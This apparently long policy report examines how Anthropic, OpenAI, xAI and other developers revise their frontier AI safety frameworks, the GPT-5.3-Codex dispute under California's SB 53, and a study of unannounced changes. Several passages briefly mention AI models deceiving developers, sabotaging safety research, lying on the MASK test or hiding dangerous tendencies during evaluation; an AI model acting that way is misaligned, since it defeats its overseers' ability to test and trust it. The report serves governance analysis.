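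In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes stronger powers in "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" built on five principles. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block releases, training runs or internal uses that posed an unacceptable risk. A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.

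Diario TI's account of the principles includes no rule for models that developers have already trained. If a company finishes a much more capable model the day before the law takes effect, legislators would have to decide whether the 60-day waiting period starts then or doesn't apply at all. An exemption would reward the rush to finish early that Shavell described. Regulators would also need to know whether the power to block a release lets them withdraw a model that thousands of businesses already use.

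Anthropic's earlier proposal, from June 2026, would give developers six months after the rules took effect to hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder. This grace period for companies does not settle whether the evaluator must examine models released before the law. If Congress left such questions open, an agency would probably answer them in regulations or guidance, which it could later change.

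## Have AI developers kept their word when they rewrote their own rules?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its safety framework eight times since it published the first version in September 2023. Researchers who studied the largest revision found that the company kept the safeguards already in use but withdrew promises about later models, in some cases only weeks before the promises would have applied. The main dispute about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is over what one of its rules meant.

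### What the frameworks promise about older models

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering "all publicly deployed models". The reports should therefore cover models released under the 2024 version of the policy as long as they remain in use. For each model, Anthropic promises to describe the evaluations and their results, the safeguards in place and how well they work.

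Anthropic can rely on evidence it already has and expects to analyse similar models together, so this is not a promise to test every old model again. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on models that might sabotage important work starts on page 17, and the part about models other than the two main ones takes up about a page (pp. 75–76). That is enough space to argue that older models are less dangerous than newer ones, but not to report new tests of each. The argument is reasonable if the newer models are more capable and the older ones have equally strong safeguards, but it could miss an older model that behaves worse than its successors.

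Anthropic also promises to keep its existing safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, for models that could help people make known biological or chemical weapons. They include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and security measures against theft of a model's weights. "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections," the company writes, adding that the details may change but the measures will stay at least as robust. It makes a weaker promise about the other safeguards described in a Risk Report. Anthropic will either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, usually in a later report, so the public might learn of a change months after it happened.

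Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests any "new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks its earlier reports do not address. It assesses an existing model again if it significantly changes how people can use the model, for example by releasing the weights, or if an update makes the model unexpectedly more capable. The framework's examples of these triggers do not include a new version of the framework, so a model that OpenAI approved under the first version can probably stay in use without new tests if nothing else changes.

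OpenAI accepts that one round of tests shows only the minimum a model can do, because people later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed" and to review safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working, but it sets no schedule.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in an area, such as cybersecurity, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to conclude that lowering them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Since the option applies to an entire area rather than a particular release, it could affect models already on sale.

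In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It applies to covered models that OpenAI "has deployed externally", which would include older ones. Risk assessments "may take place" after release, wording that leaves OpenAI to decide when an older model needs one.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it described Google DeepMind's original framework as broadly similar to its own. But Anthropic introduced Risk Reports only with version 3.0, so customers cannot infer from this similarity whether Google DeepMind makes the same promise about its older models. They would need to find that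 promise in Google DeepMind's own text.

### Breaking, changing and reinterpreting a rule

Critics often accuse developers of "breaking" a safety promise when the developers have done something else. Suppose a company's framework says that it will monitor the users of any model that scores above 50 on a test of hacking ability. Its new model scores 60. The company could leave users unmonitored in three ways:

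- **Breaking the rule:** it releases the model without monitoring while the rule still applies.
- **Changing the rule openly before acting:** it publishes a new version with a limit of 70, and then releases the model.
- **Reinterpreting the rule afterwards:** it releases the model without monitoring, and then explains that the limit was only ever meant for models that can hack without human help.

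The public faces the same danger whether a company breaks a rule, changes it or reinterprets it, but outsiders' options differ. They can prove a breach by comparing the rule with the company's conduct. If the company changes the rule first, they can object, buy from someone else or ask a regulator to act. If it reinterprets the rule, they have to show what the words meant, and the company that wrote them usually has the best evidence.

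Changing a rule openly is also less fair to people who have already relied on the old one than to new customers. A hospital choosing a supplier next month can take the new limit into account, but one that built a product on last year's model because of the old limit cannot.

The difference also matters under SB 53, which forbids a breach but allows an explained change. A developer accused of a breach therefore has a strong motive to say that its critics misread the rule.

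### Breaches that Anthropic admitted

Anthropic has itself reported some clear breaches. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and published the results on its page of policy updates (2026). It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

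Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than a minimal risk to the safety of its models. The three-day delay was trivial, but leaving out standard techniques could have mattered, because a test without them may make a model look less capable than it is. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this if Anthropic had not admitted it.

Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rule. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the short deadline had encouraged rushed testing. The new interval applied to post-training improvements, so a model that Anthropic kept improving without a large increase in computing power could go twice as long between full assessments. Anthropic published the admission and the new rule together, so readers could at least see how one had led to the other.

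A more recent case, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, is less clear. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions for trusted users, subject to access controls, so whether it broke the rule depends on whether it had properly approved the contractors.

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time it developed models at one safety level, it would have defined the tests for the next. For example, when it had a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, it would already have settled how to recognise a model that needed ASL-4. The pledge guarded against the temptation to write the next test after finishing a model and set the pass mark just above that model's score.

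Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, and recorded the change in the changelog. It explained that thresholds do not naturally come in levels, since a model can be close to one danger and far from another, and that the old approach would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which would have triggered the old pledge.

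Anthropic's explanation is plausible. The same version added a new threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, so Anthropic was still thinking about the next level. But a threshold only describes a danger. Anthropic had pledged to have the tests ready, and the replacement sets no deadline for them.

Anthropic was fairly open about this change. It gave the decision and the reason for it in the changelog. But in the shorter summary on its updates page, it described the changes in version 2.1 as minor and mentioned only the new promise, not the one it replaced.

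The second change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard defines which thieves Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Until then, the only thieves outside its scope were highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The standard therefore no longer covered, for example, a skilled engineer who planned to steal the weights and sell them for personal profit.

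Anthropic argued that insider theft was not the main danger at this level. Its biological scenario involved many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than through theft. It also believed that few employees could steal a model. As for the dangers of automated AI research, it worried more about a model sabotaging the company's work than about someone taking the weights.

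These are reasonable arguments about probability, but a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not reverse that. Anthropic explained its view of the threat but did not say whether it could have met the wider standard. This matters because a company that cannot meet its own rule a week before a release has a strong reason to decide the rule is unnecessary.

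In both cases Anthropic changed the rule before releasing the model, so it did not break the rule. But the changes made the policy less valuable as an assurance, and they look like the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

The third change was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

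Anthropic gave several reasons, the most important of which was competition. It argued that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In the introduction to its current policy, Anthropic says this "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it.

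Another reason was that capability thresholds had proved hard to apply. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that uncertain evidence did little to persuade governments or other companies to act.

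Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its future requirements alone. It quoted a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its own higher safety levels so that they would be easy to meet, which was the temptation the 2023 pledge was meant to control, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

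The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved the strongest security measures to the recommendations and replaced them with the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

### Did the new version weaken protection for existing models?

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the governance institute GovAI, found that Anthropic "is not lowering any of its existing mitigations". The ASL-3 protections stayed in place, and the update seemed to weaken only the commitment to add stronger ones in future. The 24 February update changed nothing for people using Claude models released in 2025.

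The change could still affect an older model later. Suppose Anthropic released a model in 2025 with ASL-3 protections, and in 2027 outside researchers show that a well-funded team could use it in place of the few specialists who can design a new biological weapon. The old policy envisaged stricter security at higher levels of danger, to stop states from stealing the weights. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends the stricter security to the industry but no longer promises it. The model would keep its existing safeguards but might not get the stronger ones justified by the new evidence.

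Williams and Freund also point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version made a much broader exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

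Before Version 3.0, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could reduce them if rivals did less. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. If nobody can tell what rivals are doing, the weaker safeguards stay in place, whereas the old rule would probably have kept the strong ones.

The two researchers at first reacted negatively to the change but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, which they had always considered unlikely; keep it and use the escape clause, which would tempt the company to understate how much risk it was adding; or drop it and explain why, which they preferred. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.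 They also noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

### Were people entitled to rely on it?

Holden Karnofsky, who had led the drafting of the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

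In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the policy change in advance. But he argued that the company "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and that this would make it harder for governments and other developers to trust it or coordinate with it. In a follow-up article, he wrote that many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions.

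Williams and Freund partly agree. They think Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct people who read it that way.

If this were a lawsuit, Anthropic would have a good defence. The US Supreme Court rejected the vaping companies' claim because the guidance they relied on had too many caveats, and Anthropic's policy had an escape clause and let the company revise it freely. But a safety framework is supposed to persuade the public, and Anthropic put the commitment in the policy's opening lines and the exception in a footnote that few people would read. By the definitions above, Anthropic changed a rule rather than breaking one, but the critics are right that it benefited from seeming to promise more than it had.

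Anthropic's current assurance about its ASL-3 protections has the same weakness. The company's board can amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and Anthropic has to publish the new version only by the day it takes effect. It could therefore withdraw the assurance without advance notice. The public's protection is the damage this would do to the company's reputation, a deterrent that the February revision has already tested once.

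### One promise kept, and one threshold removed

Anthropic kept one of its smaller promises in the weeks before version 3.0 removed the rule behind it. Version 2.2 set a threshold, called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of a junior, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model passed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals.

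When the company launched Claude Opus 4.5, it admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had passed this threshold. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 and decided that the model had not passed the threshold.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, which a model meets if it can compress two years of AI progress into one year. It also removed the commitment to write an affirmative case. The Risk Reports may cover some of the same points, but the AI R&D-4 test, which readers might have expected the next Claude model to face, no longer existed.

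Anthropic has since clarified the new threshold twice. After version 3.0, readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers. In April the company revised the text to specify capabilities. If AI training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, a doubled rate would fit two years of progress into one, making it 81 times more effective. In July the company added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

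The July clarification makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made it because people had begun to discuss such a case. But Anthropic put both clarifications in the policy itself, with an explanation, so anyone judging a later model could use the same wording as the company.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. It applied the associated safeguards as a precaution.

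*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left some of them out. The group said OpenAI had not put in place safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. It argued that OpenAI had therefore also broken SB 53.

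OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

The dispute is about one row of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*. The safeguards column for High cybersecurity models includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. In the next column, which explains the dangers, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its technical controls could undermine its oversight of all other risks "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI reads that phrase to mean that the safeguard is required only for models that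 also have this capability, while its critics say the safeguard applies as written.

Another table in the framework gives OpenAI some support. It lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy if the model also reaches High in a tracked area. This suggests that OpenAI had the combination in mind.

A third passage counts against OpenAI's reading. OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments that a report on safeguards against misalignment can include. This suggests that a finding that the model cannot act alone belongs in the report, where reviewers can examine the evidence, and is not a reason to skip the safeguards requirement. The critics' reading therefore seems stronger, although OpenAI's is not absurd. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

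OpenAI also treated two similar doubts differently. Because it could not be sure whether the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, it assumed that the model did. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but there it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and assumed that the model lacked such autonomy. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

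The framework requires the misalignment safeguards for large-scale use inside the company, while the allegation focused on the public release. To prove a breach, the Midas Project would have to show how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, and OpenAI holds that information.

OpenAI published its explanation on the day of the release, so it falls between an open change and a reinterpretation afterwards. It put the clarification in the system card instead of the framework that contains the rule, and the public had no time to respond. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Anthropic did this in April with its own ambiguous threshold, although it had no disputed release to defend at the time.

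The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

### Which document counts now?

Three months after the dispute, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under California's law. OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. Like Anthropic, the company now has two sets of rules.

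For cyberattacks, the new document repeats the old descriptions of High and Critical models almost word for word, as Tier 2 and Tier 3, but it does not list required safeguards for each tier. OpenAI says it will tailor its measures to a model's capability and deployment, and will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The tiers do not include the clause about misalignment safeguards, which caused the dispute.

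If a similar dispute arose today, the critics might have a weaker case. They could show that OpenAI had departed from the *Preparedness Framework*, but the company could answer that SB 53 binds it to the other document. The critics could reply that OpenAI says the two "together describe" its practices. A court would have to decide whether that statement brings the older rules under SB 53.

### A halt that was only partial

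OpenAI's rules faced a harder test in the summer of 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. When the company wrote this rule in April 2025, it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

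In July 2026 Calvin told Fortune that a model in use inside OpenAI appeared to have met the Critical criteria (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). Johnston thought so too, on "a plain reading".

OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had concluded on 7 August, from preliminary evidence, that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold. It had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

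This was a burden, and OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored activities. But the halt was partial, because some training and testing already met the new security requirements. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they could meet them.

This followed the rule only if those requirements amount to the Critical standard that ends a halt, and OpenAI did not say in the post that they do. It promised to "evolve" the framework to bring the new safeguards together, so it was still writing the standard when it already had a model that might need it. Anthropic's abandoned 2023 pledge would have required Anthropic to write the standard before it had such a model.

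The new measures also apply to existing models. OpenAI now requires the expanded monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and for all evaluations that involve tools, on any model at least as capable as one called Sol, regardless of when it was released. But the rule covers training and testing inside the company, and the post contains no equivalent promise about how customers use those older models.

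## Can an outsider see what a developer changed in its rules?

Anyone who has kept both versions of a safety framework can compare them line by line. Most readers have only the current version and the developer's description of the revision, which is often incomplete. In *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute compared successive frameworks with what the developers published about each revision, and found that they had clearly announced just over a third of the important changes.

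Customers would notice if a developer withdrew last year's model, but probably not if it dropped its promise to keep monitoring that model for misuse.

Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 Seoul summit. Seven of them had published at least two versions, which gave 19 revisions to examine. The developers had accounted for these in four ways:

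- a redline, which marks every insertion and deletion (five revisions, all by Anthropic);
- an itemised changelog, which lists individual changes (six);
- a narrative, usually an announcement post (four);
- no account at all (four, all by xAI, which makes the Grok models).

Anthropic published a redline for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest, in which it dropped its commitment to pause.

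### How to count a silent change

Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve of the revisions, eight with a changelog or narrative and xAI's four. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" to "may". Zhu recorded whether each one stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, and then looked for new commitments. This produced 710 entries.

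Zhu counted only material changes, including changes to who carries out a commitment or what the developer will disclose. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence with the same force is not. Zhu then asked what someone who read only the developer's account would learn about each material change. These real examples show the possible answers:

| Developer | Old commitment | New commitment | Developer's account | Classification |
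|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | Do not release a model that reaches the "high" risk level | Release it if proven safeguards reduce the risk enough | The changelog gives the old rule and the new one | Announced |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
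| OpenAI, 2025 | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing | Use outside evaluators at OpenAI's discretion | The twelve-item changelog does not mention it | Silent |

A reader of Microsoft's changelog would know that the timetable had changed, but not whether the discussions would become more or less frequent.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict version counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient version does not. If a revision makes M material changes, of which the developer partially announces P and leaves S silent, then:

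strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contained 41 commitments. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI weakened, removed or moved 30 of them, strengthened two and left nine materially unchanged. It also added ten new commitments, which brings the number of material changes (M) to 42. OpenAI clearly announced 18 of these changes in its changelog, partially announced 14 and left out 10. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is 24/42, or 57 per cent. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out, is 10/42, or 24 per cent.

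One change missing from the changelog could affect models already in use. A new footnote says that if a model is below the High threshold, versions that OpenAI derives from it by fine-tuning it, compressing it or using it to train a smaller model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. A customer using an updated version of an older model would have had to find the footnote to know this.

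### What the developers left out

The eight revisions with an account contained 392 material changes. On the strict reading, 252 of them (64 per cent) were silent, and on the lenient reading, 118 (30 per cent) were. The readings differ on 134 changes, about a third of the total, where the account pointed to the right area but did not explain the change. On the strict reading, the share of silent changes ranged from 48 per cent for Google DeepMind's April 2026 update to 86 per cent for Microsoft's.

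These rates depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. One vague changelog line that covers five commitments can count as five silent changes. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the framework, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. These lower rates are more useful to a reader deciding which sections to reread, and the higher ones to a customer who relies on one particular promise.

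Changelogs performed slightly better than narratives, with strict rates of 61 and 70 per cent, and accounts with more separate items tended to identify more of the changes. With only eight revisions, both patterns could be due to chance. Length did not help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet it left out 27 of the 86 material changes and only partially announced another 31. It did not mention that Anthropic had ended its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

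Across all twelve revisions, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (75 per cent). Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is still 70 per cent.

The 75 per cent figure also excludes 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes, so the figure does not show that the frameworks as a whole became 75 per cent weaker. But a new commitment on another subject does little to help someone who relied on one that was weakened.

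Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Developers were about as likely to mention the area of a change in either case, but less likely to make the change itself clear when they had loosened a rule. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

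### How reliable are these figures?

Language models did most of the classification. Zhu had a version of Claude make the first pass, then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the others. The same model repeated the task three times without seeing the earlier answers. Zhu re-examined the 249 entries on which any run disagreed with the existing classification, then had fresh copies of the model classify them again.

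Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 entries. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and on its direction. It was only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions.

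The checks cut the lenient rate from 53 per cent to 30, because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced, but the strict rate fell only from 67 per cent to 64. In the sample of 50, the other two models gave strict rates of 52 and 55 per cent, against 58 for Zhu's classification. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that developers fail to announce more than half of their material changes clearly, but the share they omit altogether is much less certain.

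No person other than Zhu classified the changes independently, and Zhu also wrote the classification rules. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the developers in the study. Anthropic's two traced revisions had strict rates of 56 and 67 per cent, close to the average, so there is no obvious sign that the models favoured Anthropic. Zhu released the texts and classifications so that others can check them.

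The study also makes no comparison with other industries, so Zhu's figures don't show whether banks or drug companies describe changes to their own safety policies just as poorly or much better.

### Weakened without an explanation

The percentages count all material changes equally, although some affect older models far more than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without clear justification.

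Some of Google DeepMind's changes to its rules concerned released models. The earlier version listed the evidence the company would use to monitor them, including misuse incidents and continued testing. The next version referred only to "post-market monitoring". The earlier version also said the company "will" update a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. The new version said it "may" do so if its monitoring makes this seem necessary. The company therefore dropped a fairly specific promise of continued attention to models released under the earlier version.

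In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside experts or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications.

These changes in wording do not prove that either company did less. A developer might simplify its public document while improving its internal work, or drop a promise because it learned that the promise was badly designed. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has learned something or retreated. In an updated text, they cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as a revision for which the company explained its reasons at length. Zhu's count for the same revision suggests that a developer can explain its main decision thoroughly and still leave readers unaware of many smaller ones.

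### Why a justification is not enough

California's SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but the section containing this duty (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) does not require them to list the changes or keep the old version online.

Suppose a developer has promised to test every released model for biological risks twice a year, publish the results and tell customers if a safeguard fails. It then revises its framework to test once a year, publish only a summary and tell customers "where appropriate". It explains that it has "simplified its commitments for released models to focus resources on the greatest risks". That may be a genuine justification, but customers could not learn from it that the company had halved the testing or might no longer tell them about a failed safeguard.

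The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires slightly more. A developer that signs the code must include a changelog describing "how and why" it updated its framework, with a version number and a date. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. But a general line like Microsoft's would probably satisfy the word "how", and the measure does not say that the changelog must be public.

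This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a signatory has complied. xAI signed the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Zhu found no published account of xAI's June 2026 revision, but the company may have given one to the AI Office.

The AI Office can already make the comparison because signatories send it each new version. Zhu suggests that it could calculate a silent revision rate for all signatories without new legal powers. The code also has signatories assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own frameworks and identify any lapses, which comparing texts cannot reveal.

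California's SB 53 requires developers to justify changes, but there is no sign yet that it has made their accounts more complete. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent for the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect.

Zhu proposes a duty to list each material change to a commitment, along with its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. To test how much a redline adds, Zhu traced one more revision, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1. The revision made five material changes to a framework of about 60 commitments, and the redline marked all five. The two prose accounts Anthropic published alongside it left out one change and only partially announced another. A reader without the redline would therefore have missed 20 per cent of the changes, or 40 per cent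 if the partially announced one is counted as missed.

A redline has weaknesses too. Anthropic's marked 15 passages, six of them editorial, and none of the company's accounts gave the direction of two of the five material changes. In a longer revision, a developer could bury an important change among hundreds of trivial edits. Zhu considers a redline enough to satisfy the proposed duty, but a list and a redline together would work better. Readers could use the list to see where to look and the redline to check whether the developer had left anything out. Providing both would take little extra work, since ordinary software can compare two documents automatically.

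A list of changes would make it easier to object to a weaker rule, but would not prevent the developer from adopting one. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, complains that current law does nothing to stop a company from weakening commitments that become inconvenient.

### Watching the documents from outside

An outside archive is still necessary, because some changes never appear as a new version. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label or web address. Most of the differences were trivial, but in early 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a narrower text also called version 1.1. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available, but the replacement left out those that only matched them.

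Developers can also withdraw old versions of their rules. Anthropic's compliance framework, the separate document it wrote for SB 53, has a changelog covering four versions. The company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can see its description of the changes but cannot check it against the earlier texts.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, keeps a public log called Watchtower, which records edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had deleted from its website several voluntary commitments it had made with the Biden administration in 2023. They included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias, and Anthropic appeared to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic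 quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The monitoring revealed that text had been deleted and prompted this public assurance, but it could not show whether Anthropic was carrying out the pledges before or after the deletion.

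An old version of a developer's rules is most useful when someone can compare it with a published result. In August 2025, xAI set a limit that barred a model from use if it lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

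In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general promise to decide whether each risk was acceptable. It did not publish a description of the change, so a customer who had chosen Grok 4.1 Thinking because of the limit could learn that it was gone only by comparing the two versions. An update that made the model lie more often would no longer break a numerical rule.

Monitoring a developer's published texts can also lead directly to an allegation about its conduct. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of an AI system, and then released new models without doing so. An outsider can investigate this kind of claim by reading the commitment and searching for the missing document. If a developer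 promises to keep monitoring an older model's users, or to test the model again privately, there is no public document to look for.

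## Can an outsider establish which rules a model falls under?

An exemption for earlier models depends on facts about a model's history, most of which are held by the developer. Outsiders can usually find out when a model went on sale, but they can rarely check when its training began or how much computation the training used. They can show that the model has changed only if someone recorded what it was like before.

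Outside testers seldom see more than a model's answers and its documentation. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this access cannot support the strongest safety claims, because a model that hides a dangerous tendency during a test gives the same answers as one that never had it. A model's history is at least as hard to infer from its answers. If a model without web access accurately describes events of August 2025, a tester can infer that some of its training took place after them, but not when the training began.

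### When training began

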